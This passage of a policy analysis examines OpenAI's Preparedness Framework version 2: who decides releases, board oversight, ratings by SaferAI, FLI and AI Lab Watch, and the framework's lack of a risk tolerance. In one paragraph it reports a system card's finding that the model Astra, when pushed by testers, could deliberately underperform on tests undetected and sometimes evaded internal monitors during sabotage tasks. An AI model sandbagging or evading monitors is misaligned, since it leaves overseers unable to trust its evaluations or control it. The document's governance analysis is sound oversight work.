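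3. OpenAI Leadership decides on the resources for this work. Version 2 sets no minimum for staff, computing power or testing time.
4. The model scores above the preset mark in automated tests. The group can declare it High, ask for a deep dive, or decide that the score is misleading. It may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to.
5. The staff choose the safeguards, the way to measure each one and the mark it must reach. OpenAI warns that its published examples are not "a definitive checklist". The group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.
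6. The group recommends two more months of testing. OpenAI Leadership can reject this and release the model on schedule. It could also have made the decision without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".
7. The Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. But version 2 does not require either body to approve a release beforehand. If the directors do nothing, the launch goes ahead.

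OpenAI Leadership can also change the framework itself. The group reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and Leadership decides. Here too, the board can reverse the decision.

It is unclear whether the CEO would break the policy by releasing the model at step 6. OpenAI states that it does not deploy High models until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and it makes the group responsible for assessing whether it has. If the group's finding is binding, releasing the model against it is a breach. But OpenAI also gives its leaders the job of "accepting any residual risks", so a CEO could argue that the policy allows the release. Coggins and colleagues assume that the CEO may overrule the group. This matters because OpenAI invites employees to report violations of the framework, and if the CEO may overrule the group, the release would not be a violation they could report.

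### Who sits on the board's committee

If the CEO can overrule the advisers, the board is the remaining check inside OpenAI. Coggins and colleagues dismissed that check partly because, they wrote, the CEO "currently co-leads" the Safety and Security Committee. They cited the May 2024 announcement in which OpenAI created the committee and named Sam Altman as one of its four leaders.

That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the committee would become an independent oversight body. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam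 Altman* reported that Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had left the committee.

The claim was about a year out of date when the paper appeared. The error matters because the paper repeats the claim in its summary and uses it to argue that the committee lacks independence. Altman did remain on the full board, which could reverse his decisions.

The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public mission) controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained concessions. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members did sit on the OpenAI board. Under the conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025),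 the nonprofit must have a second director, besides the chair, who serves only the nonprofit, within a year.

In September 2026 the watchdog coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not yet named one. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is only an observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. His appointment makes the committee more expert and somewhat more independent than the one Coggins and colleagues described.

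### Whether the board is a real backstop

The committee also has more power than version 2 gives it. In version 2, OpenAI wrote only that the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary, though OpenAI (2025) had stated two months earlier that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) goes further. In it, OpenAI agreed that:

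- the committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it;
- a contract will give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security;
- on those matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

A San Francisco court can hear disputes about this agreement, so the attorney general could try to enforce it. That answers part of the complaint that nothing binds OpenAI's leaders. The agreement came a month after Coggins and colleagues finished their analysis. But it does not require the committee to use the power it grants, and it does not mention the Preparedness Framework, so the committee would not violate the agreement merely by letting the CEO ignore the Safety Advisory Group.

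Critics doubted that the nonprofit would ever act. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript cited by Not For Private Gain, he described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions had often caused other delays and that it had met no pushback.

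This sworn testimony is evidence that the board has some real power. Not For Private Gain found it encouraging, but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The coalition also found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has any staff of its own. If it doesn't, its members depend on the company they oversee for most of their information. OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right or its definition of a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends.

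### What outsiders cannot check

For each major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for going ahead. For models above the High threshold, it also promises to publish information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarize this material to protect its intellectual property or for safety. It does not promise to publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although it records it internally and lets employees request a summary.

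With the hypothetical cyber model, the group might recommend release and the CEO agree, or the group might ask for two more months and the CEO overrule it. OpenAI could publish the same tests, the same safeguards and much the same reasons in both cases. Readers could criticize those reasons, but they would learn that the company's own experts had disagreed with them only if an employee or a director disclosed it.

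OpenAI does publish unflattering results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Outsiders can weigh these findings, but they still cannot learn how close the decision was or what result would have stopped the release.

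The halt at the Critical level is similarly hard to check. After OpenAI warned about Astra on 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But version 2 calls for a halt, and OpenAI wrote on 18 August that some training and testing of Astra continued under its strictest security controls. OpenAI later reported that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally placed Astra at Critical.

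To defend this sequence, OpenAI could argue that the halt applies only once it has decided that a model is Critical, or that it had already specified adequate safeguards by the time it resumed. Either defense may be right. But OpenAI chose the date of the designation, and version 2 contains no Critical standard for judging the safeguards, which Not For Private Gain described as "improvised at the moment of need". So an outsider who knows the dates still can't tell whether OpenAI followed its rule.

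### The case for discretion

Some of this latitude is hard to avoid, because tests for dangerous capabilities are still new and their scores can be wrong. A score may be too high because the model saw the answers in its training data, or too low because the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. A policy that tied every decision to a score would carry these errors into its decisions.

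Judgment can also make OpenAI more cautious, as when it acted on its doubts about Astra after only a few days of tests. If version 2 had required proof that the model was Critical, the company could have waited until September to tighten its controls.

Speed is a good reason for the "filibuster" clause too. If a model turns out to be dangerous in the middle of the night, the CEO should be able to shut it down without calling a meeting. Version 2 has a fast track for such emergencies, where the chair of the advisory group works directly with the leaders. But OpenAI did not limit the clause to emergencies or to decisions that increase safety. It could let its leaders pause a model on their own but require the group's agreement to release one. California's agreement with OpenAI is already one-sided in this way, since it lets the committee be stricter than the thresholds but gives it no power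 to relax them. Requiring agreement would slow some launches and delay their benefits, such as better tools for people who defend computer networks.

Giving the final decision to one person also has an advantage, because everyone then knows who is responsible. That only works if others can find out what the person decided and what advice they rejected. Coggins and colleagues recommend guaranteed time, resources and independence for the Safety Advisory Group, and a structure that relies less on one person's judgment. A smaller step would be for OpenAI to publish the group's recommendation for each major release and state whether the leaders followed it. OpenAI already offers its employees a summary of the recommendation, and the leaders would still make the decisions if it were published.

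## Scores from ratings organisations

OpenAI's framework leaves its leaders a lot of discretion, but so do its rivals' frameworks. Two ratings organisations rank OpenAI's second among them, though both score it poorly. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies risk management, gave it 33%, one percentage point less than Anthropic's. A panel of experts working for the Future of Life Institute gave it a C+, compared with a B- for Anthropic.

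### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues, who carried out SaferAI's study, compared the frameworks of twelve companies with 65 criteria. They derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four dimensions:

- risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it expects them to arise;
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts, and what results oblige it to act;
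- risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they keep working;
- risk governance: who decides, who advises and who checks.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the overall score, and the criteria within it carry different weights. A company can get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on a criterion. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

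Scores under this method depend heavily on wording, and "we may" earns less than "we will". On "speak-up culture", for example, OpenAI got 25% because its framework tells employees how to report violations but does not promise to protect them from retaliation. Microsoft got 75% for reporting channels that include such protection.

| Dimension | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median of 12 companies | Best practices combined |
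|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 35% | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 54%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so OpenAI's 33% should not be read as a failing grade. It is more useful to compare OpenAI with what other AI companies have already promised. OpenAI is 40 points short of the best combined practice on governance, and between 11 and 16 points short on the other three dimensions. It could improve most by adopting other companies' rules about who makes decisions and who checks them, which is also where Coggins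 and colleagues had their strongest case.

The one-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic means very little. OpenAI leads on two dimensions, and Anthropic's overall lead depends on governance. If governance counted for 15% of the total instead of 25%, with the other dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. The researchers also scored the policy Anthropic had in May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that no longer commits it to pause on its own. OpenAI's April 2025 text is still its latest.

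### OpenAI's governance scores

OpenAI's governance scores range from the highest in the study to zero.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Highest score | Reason for OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | 90% | 90% (OpenAI) | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Risk committee of the board | 90% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% (six companies) | Says who decides and on what basis |
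| Reports to senior management | 75% | 75% (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports |
| Ability to challenge management | 50% | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) | The group can object, but leaders can decide without it |
| External audit | 50% | 90% (G42) | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but not of compliance with the framework |
| Speak-up culture | 25% | 90% (Anthropic, G42) | A reporting channel, but no promise against retaliation |
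| Sharing information with peers and government | 10% | 90% (Anthropic, G42) | Does not specify what it would share |
| Internal audit | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) | None described |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) | None described |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 90% (G42) | None described |

Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to the board, so that directors do not have to rely on the managers who run those controls. OpenAI's score of zero for internal audit therefore adds to the concern that the part-time directors on its safety committee depend on the company for information.

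The two scores of 90% are easier to misread because Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, a limitation they acknowledge. OpenAI scores highly for having an advisory group with written duties. The CEO's power to choose the group's members and reject its advice lowers that score only slightly. OpenAI's score of only 50% for "ability to challenge management" partly reflects this power, but it was still the joint highest.

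Some of the best practices in the table come from companies with less at stake. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises yearly external audits and has a management committee for AI risk. The researchers suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses. This affects the best-practice column but not OpenAI's own scores beside it.

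### Commitments and conduct

SaferAI scored only the frameworks, leaving out system cards, research papers and other policies. It had counted all public documents in its first ratings, in 2024. It narrowed the scope because companies publish very different amounts of material, and because a framework is a continuing commitment while a system card describes a single model.

Scoring only the framework's text makes the comparison fairer, but it can leave out things a company does in practice. OpenAI's 25% for speak-up culture does not reflect the separate whistleblower policy it publishes. The company also lost marks because the framework doesn't commit it to alert anyone when a model reaches Critical. Neither its public warning about Astra in August 2026 nor its admission that month about unmonitored internal runs would have changed its score.

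News coverage has blurred the distinction between what companies promise and what they do. When SaferAI released an earlier round of ratings in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI is partly responsible for the confusion, because the scale in its study uses the word "implementation" to describe the top marks. But the researchers could not see what companies had implemented. A low score is good evidence that a company has promised little, but much weaker evidence that it does little.

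The scores also depend on judgment, and the researchers concede that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores so that readers can check them. At least one of OpenAI's best results looks generous. OpenAI got the highest score, 63%, for its coverage of known risks, partly because it divides autonomy into what the study calls "tracked subcategories", such as self-replication and sandbagging. In version 2, these are only Research Categories, so OpenAI got credit for a list that includes dangers it had stopped tracking.

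Other high marks have better support. OpenAI got 90%, more than any other company, for explaining how its testers try to draw out a model's full capabilities. It also tied with three other companies for the highest score on committing to halt development, but that score was only 50%, and OpenAI lost marks because it did not address withdrawing a model it had already released. None of the twelve companies scored well on stating how much risk they would accept.

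The study's section on commitments that "weakened over time" concerns xAI and Google DeepMind, which changed their frameworks while the researchers were working, so it is not evidence that OpenAI's commitments weakened. xAI, for example, replaced "would" with "may" in several promises. The researchers did not score version 1 of OpenAI's framework, so the study does not measure whether version 2 is weaker. Their only specific remark on that question is a footnote about the search for unknown risks, which OpenAI dropped.

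### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their frameworks. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which OpenAI and four others answered. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford.

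The experts then gave each company letter grades by domain. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every domain. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, and averaged them within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

The framework therefore accounts for a sixth of OpenAI's overall grade, so that grade is the wrong one to cite as a verdict on the framework. The rest depends on factors such as lawsuits over users' suicides, military contracts, lobbying and performance on safety benchmarks. Companies can also earn credit for answering the Institute's own survey.

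Compared with SaferAI's method, this one can take account of what companies do, and its grades come from experts who took no part in collecting the evidence. But it is harder to check, because the Institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, although it publishes the evidence and some of their comments. The Institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgments. One expert, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

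### OpenAI's grades since 2024

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* reported that OpenAI received a D+. Anthropic came first with a C. OpenAI's grade rose to a C (2.10) in July 2025 and a C+ (2.31) in December 2025, then fell back to a C (2.28) in July 2026.

The last change is a drop of 0.03 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. It lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+ to a C because a C+ begins at 2.3 and the Institute appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, counts as a C+ even though it is closer to a B-. The report is inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, which is a C in the summary table and a C+ in the text of the results chapter. If all seven experts had graded all six domains, a one-step change in about four of their 42 grades for OpenAI would be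 enough to produce the whole drop.

The domain grades moved more than the total, as a comparison with Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the December edition, shows.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C+ | C |
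| Information sharing | B | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |

OpenAI's grade for its framework did not change, as one would expect, since the text had not changed. Its largest fall was in risk assessment, but Anthropic also fell there, from a B to a C+, and the Institute still put OpenAI in the lead. The experts complained that no company had run trials with human participants to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm. They also found almost no truly independent review of companies' tests. The fall in both leaders' grades suggests that the panel had become stricter, or expected more of stronger models, at least as much as it suggests that OpenAI had become careless.

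Comparisons across more editions are less reliable because the panel and the criteria have changed. Between the last two editions, two experts left and one joined, and the Institute added indicators for major safety incidents and military use. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework between the D+ and the first C, but one cannot tell from the Index how much of that improvement, if any, was due to the new text.

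### What the reviewers wrote about the framework

In July 2026 the reviewers criticised the framework for permitting "leadership to override" the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to OpenAI is to remove that power. SaferAI gave OpenAI its highest governance score for the same group.

The Institute also recommended that OpenAI:

- make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders, and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one;
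- assess the risks of using a model inside the company before such use becomes widespread;
- bring its lobbying into line with its stated commitments on safety.

It had already asked for measurable and enforceable thresholds in December 2025. It did credit OpenAI with strong external testing and with assessing a comparatively broad range of risks.

One reviewer wrote that OpenAI had rolled back commitments in version 2, which "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". This fairly describes the clause about rivals' releases, though it omits the conditions. OpenAI had added the clause fifteen months earlier, so the remark is not evidence that the company weakened its commitments again in 2026.

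The Institute's summary goes further, listing OpenAI with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approach a dangerous threshold. This claim needs qualification for OpenAI. The halt in version 2 is looser than the old rule because it sets no fixed score to return to, and it could end sooner if a rival's release led OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards. But version 2 does not make the halt depend on whether competitors also stop. Anthropic's change was more direct. According to the reviewers, it replaced a unilateral pause with the "consideration" of one, contingent on competitors.

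The harshest phrase in the summary is that the retreat has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the detailed findings, one reviewer makes this judgment about Anthropic, not OpenAI. The summary applies it to all four companies, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) then reported it as the view of the whole panel.

The evidence given to the reviewers also had gaps. The grading sheet on frameworks covers Anthropic's main safety policy and a separate document about its legal duties, but for OpenAI it covers only version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework six days before the cut-off. That document covers reporting serious incidents to outsiders and also manipulation, which the Institute credited Google DeepMind for addressing. Including it might have helped OpenAI's grade.

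Another entry probably helped OpenAI more than it should have. Under the identification of unknown risks, the sheet cites OpenAI's red-teaming and bug bounties for its corporate, research and product systems. These methods find security holes but would not reveal a new kind of danger from a model. SaferAI gave every company 10% or less on the same subject.

### AI Lab Watch and the overlap between ratings

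Zach Stein-Perlman, who had reviewed version 2 when it came out, also ran a scoreboard called AI Lab Watch (2025). In July 2025 it gave OpenAI 17%, behind Anthropic with 27% and Google DeepMind with 21%. The most heavily weighted of its seven categories were risk assessment (27%) and the prevention of scheming (21%), meaning efforts to stop models from secretly working against their developers. OpenAI got 32% for risk assessment, 37% for supporting safety research, 2% for preventing scheming, and 0% both for planning and for preparing the extreme security that much more powerful models might need.

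OpenAI ranks lower here because the ratings measure different things. Stein-Perlman scored companies on a range of safety work, whereas SaferAI scored their promises. This difference also affected other companies' rankings, with Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but far behind it on AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues argue that such results complement each other. Their study is the most relevant of the three for a reader interested in the Preparedness Framework itself.

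The ratings are also less independent of one another than they look. The Future of Life Institute based its framework grades on SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, though its own experts did the grading. It used Stein-Perlman's record of the companies' research for its existential safety grades. SaferAI and the Institute both ranked OpenAI's framework second, but they were judging much the same evidence. Neither had seen how OpenAI would apply the framework to Astra, because the Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra.

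## The missing risk tolerance

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI defines how much harm counts as severe, but not how likely that harm must be for the company to refuse to release a model. Critics are right that the framework therefore lacks a risk tolerance, which requires a probability as well as a severity. Their case is weaker if they want a number that alone would decide each release, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well enough.

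### Severity without probability

Consider an event that would kill 1,000 people, which is near the lower end of what OpenAI calls severe harm. Multiplying the deaths by the yearly chance of the event gives the expected deaths per year:

- At a chance of 1 in 100, the result is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 expected deaths a year.
- At a chance of 1 in 1,000,000, it is 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, or an average of one death every thousand years.

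The first risk is 10,000 times as large as the second. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and that wording rules out neither. If OpenAI knowingly accepted a 1 in 100 chance of such an event, a critic could not show from the text that it had broken its rule, though nothing suggests that OpenAI would do so.

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI promises to "evaluate the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" once safeguards are in place. It also expects the Safety Advisory Group to recommend longer-term changes that keep residual risks "at acceptable levels". However, OpenAI has not disclosed what likelihood of severe harm it would consider acceptable.

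Version 1 of the framework also lacked a risk tolerance, so the 2025 rewrite did not remove one. In 2023 OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that this name was wrong, because OpenAI defined the levels by what a model could do and not by the likelihood and severity of harm. They called such levels capability thresholds, the term OpenAI uses in version 2.

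### Limits in other industries

Regulators of other dangerous activities often do set numbers. Koessler and her co-authors, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, collected these examples:

| Activity | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | No second limit given |
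| UK nuclear power | The death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

Many industries set two risk limits and require companies to keep any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must then keep adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. OpenAI has no comparable rule for deciding when it has done enough. The Next Web reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% computing overhead. That is a substantial expense, but without a risk limit, outsiders cannot tell whether it is too much or too little.

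The table also shows that stating a risk as a number does not settle whether it is acceptable. A 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths is a hundred times the British limit for transporting dangerous substances. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance would satisfy the British rule but is a thousand times what the Swiss authorities call unacceptable. OpenAI could not simply copy one of these limits, because they apply to particular activities, often in particular places, whereas people all over the world use its models for almost anything.

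### From a tolerance to a safeguard

In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues used a model of risk management with three linked parts:

1. **Risk tolerance:** the most risk the company will accept.
2. **Key risk indicator:** a measurable sign, available before release, that the risk may exceed the tolerance unless the company adds safeguards. A score on a test of dangerous capabilities can serve as one.
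3. **Key control indicator:** a measure of how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that score.

An invented example shows how risk indicators, risk tolerance and safeguards connect. Suppose ten groups a year try to use a model to make a weapon that would kill 1,000 people. The risk indicator is passing a certain laboratory test, and any model that passes would give each group a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the chance of an attack is then about 1 in 100 a year. If the company tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, its safeguards must stop 99% of the groups. If it tolerates only 1 in 1,000,000, they must stop 99.99%.

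In this example, the tolerance determines how good the safeguards have to be. Without a tolerance, a company can report how well its safeguards work, but readers cannot tell whether that is good enough. A refusal rate like Astra's 91.5% would miss both targets if refusals were the only protection. OpenAI also monitors use and limits access, which should help. But a determined attacker can keep trying after a refusal, so the true protection is weaker than the rate suggests. Version 2 sets no minimum refusal rate that Astra had to meet.

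### OpenAI's marks

OpenAI got 16% for setting a risk tolerance, the second-highest mark among the twelve companies, after Meta with 22%. Its marks for the indicators were mostly better:

| What the researchers looked for | OpenAI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Setting a tolerance, overall** | **16%** | Combines the next four rows |
| A tolerance in words | 50% | Defines severe harm and describes disasters, but sets no explicit maximum |
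| A tolerance partly in numbers | 10% | Gives figures for severity but not for probability |
| Severity multiplied by probability | 0% | None |
| A process for choosing the tolerance | 0% | No public consultation, advice from regulators or comparison with other industries |
| Risk indicators in words | 50% | High and Critical are fairly specific, but some terms are imprecise |
| Risk indicators in numbers | 25% | A few baselines, and a fivefold speed-up for AI research |
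| Targets for safeguards against misuse, in words | 75% | Covers resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring and trusted access |
| The same targets in numbers | 10% | Wants monitors to catch most harmful behavior, but gives no rate |
| Targets for security, in words | 10% | Lists practices without defining how much security is enough |
| Showing that safeguards keep risk below the tolerance | 25% | Links capabilities to safeguards, but does not show in advance that the safeguards suffice |

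No company in the study combined severity with probability, so OpenAI's zero there does not set it apart from its rivals.

The 50% for a tolerance in words looks generous. The researchers gave it partly because OpenAI describes what Critical capabilities could cause, such as a new biological agent that kills millions, and they took this to imply what the company finds unacceptable. But OpenAI describes these disasters to explain why a capability is dangerous. It does not say what chance of them it would accept, and it has since released a Critical model with safeguards. If the researchers had given 25% for the definition of severe harm alone, OpenAI's overall mark for setting a tolerance would have been about 9%.

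The 25% in the last row matters more for judging the framework. Stelling and her co-authors wanted companies to argue, before any model reached the threshold, that safeguards of a given strength would keep the risk low enough. Google DeepMind got the highest mark, 50%, because it linked its security levels to the specific harm a stolen model could do. But no company can complete such an argument without first defining "low enough".

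The researchers also marked OpenAI down for the clause that lets it reduce its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model. They objected that the risk OpenAI accepts would then depend partly on other companies. Koessler and her co-authors had already warned in 2024 that if each company counts its competitors' expected models as part of the existing danger, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A fixed tolerance would not remove the competitive pressure, but it would show how far a company had moved from its earlier standard.

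### Whether the probabilities can be estimated

The best reply to this criticism is that OpenAI cannot yet calculate the level of risk it would have to compare with a tolerance. Airlines and regulators can draw on long records of flights and accidents, but AI developers have few past incidents to learn from, and they worry most about rare disasters, some of which nobody may have thought of. Developers also lack some of the relevant information. Koessler and colleagues noted that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many people want to carry out an attack and how capable those people are.

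Small errors in estimating each step of an attack also multiply. OpenAI tests whether a model can help with five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose a company estimated that an attacker had a 1 in 10 chance of completing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. The estimated chance of completing all five would be 1 in 100,000. If each estimate were half the true value, the real chance would be 32 times higher, or about 1 in 3,000. By publishing "1 in 100,000", the company would appear to know far more than it did.

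The company making the estimate would also have an interest in a low result. If a release depends on staying below a limit, slightly optimistic estimates at each stage can bring the total under it, and the calculation will still look rigorous. Koessler and her co-authors suggest having different people, including outsiders, estimate each stage so that nobody can easily steer the total. They also suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own.

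A related reply is that capability thresholds can serve much of the purpose of a risk tolerance. Testing whether a model can break into a hardened browser is much more reliable than estimating how many people will die as a result. A threshold can also make a company more cautious than a risk estimate would, because a policy that ignores likelihood will restrict a model with a dangerous capability even if few people have both the wish and the means to use that capability.

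Koessler and her co-authors accept much of this. They recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, as OpenAI does. But they want companies to set those thresholds by first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then mapping how a model could cause the harm, and finally working out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. The risk limit would inform this choice but not dictate it, so a company could keep a threshold that seemed too lax if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate.

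OpenAI does at least part of the second step, since it develops threat models for each Tracked Category, but it has not published the first. Its High thresholds for biology and cybersecurity may therefore correspond to very different chances of severe harm, and nobody outside the company can tell which is more dangerous to reach. A common limit, such as a number of expected deaths, would make the two comparable and help OpenAI decide where extra safety work would do the most good.

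Uncertain estimates can still be useful if exceeding a limit triggers a further check rather than an automatic ban. Koessler and her co-authors propose that a company over the limit could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to order more tests. OpenAI could adopt such a rule using a range of estimates, with the assumptions behind them clearly stated. If even the optimistic end of the range were above the limit, uncertainty would no longer be a good excuse for going ahead.

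The difficulty of estimating risk is also only a partial excuse for not setting a tolerance, because OpenAI can set a target for safeguards without predicting terrorist attacks. Stelling and her co-authors concede that mature methods for setting tolerances and measuring AI risks may not exist yet, but they give the example of a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. OpenAI already measures something similar, and Version 2 requires its staff to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. If OpenAI published those thresholds before testing a model, outsiders could see whether it had passed, although they still could not tell whether the thresholds were strict enough.

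### Who should choose the number

OpenAI could also object that a private company should not decide how many deaths society should risk. Koessler and her co-authors agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set such limits. Setting them takes more than technical knowledge, because someone must weigh possible deaths against benefits such as new medicines and decide how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Maritime regulators have tried to estimate from airline revenues how much benefit justifies a given risk of death. That method would work poorly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in the revenue of the company whose model helped make it.

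But without a public limit, OpenAI still decides how much risk to accept whenever it releases a powerful model. It could ask the public or regulators for advice without waiting for a law, and it scored zero on the process for choosing a tolerance because version 2 includes no such step.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide what it covers. Koessler and her co-authors suggest that a twelve-month period might suit companies' yearly planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A separate limit for each model would also let risks add up. If OpenAI accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster from every model and released ten in a year, the total could approach 1 in 1,000. American rocket-launch regulators dealt with a similar problem by replacing separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single combined limit.

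### Risk acceptance in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI came closer to answering the objection in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document on its legal duties, has a section called "Systemic risk acceptance determination". Systemic risks here are the catastrophic risks defined in California's law and the systemic risks defined in the EU's. Together with the sections around it, it commits OpenAI to the following procedure:

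1. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offense, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but not yet from harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model, compares the results with its capability tiers and allows a safety margin.
3. It considers the risk that remains, taking into account "the scale and probability of harm" and the strength of the safeguards.
4. If that risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", it does not release the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk".
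5. It writes down why the risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

The first and last steps improve on version 2. OpenAI now says it estimates probability for three kinds of risk, and it has to give a reason for accepting the remaining risk. A written reason that lists the conditions that would undermine it is also harder to revise quietly after an accident.

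The procedure still does not state an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI gives no probability in its account of risk acceptance, its tiers or its rules on mitigation. It describes the tiers for cyber offense as "measurable thresholds" that incorporate risk estimates, but the published tiers describe in words what a model can do. The fourth step is again judged by whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimized the risk. A company could estimate a 1 in 100 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, call it acceptable, record its reasons and still be following the procedure.

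The safety margin does not set a risk tolerance either. As an example of the margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. This is a sensible precaution against underestimating a model, but it does not limit the chance of harm once the safeguards are in place.

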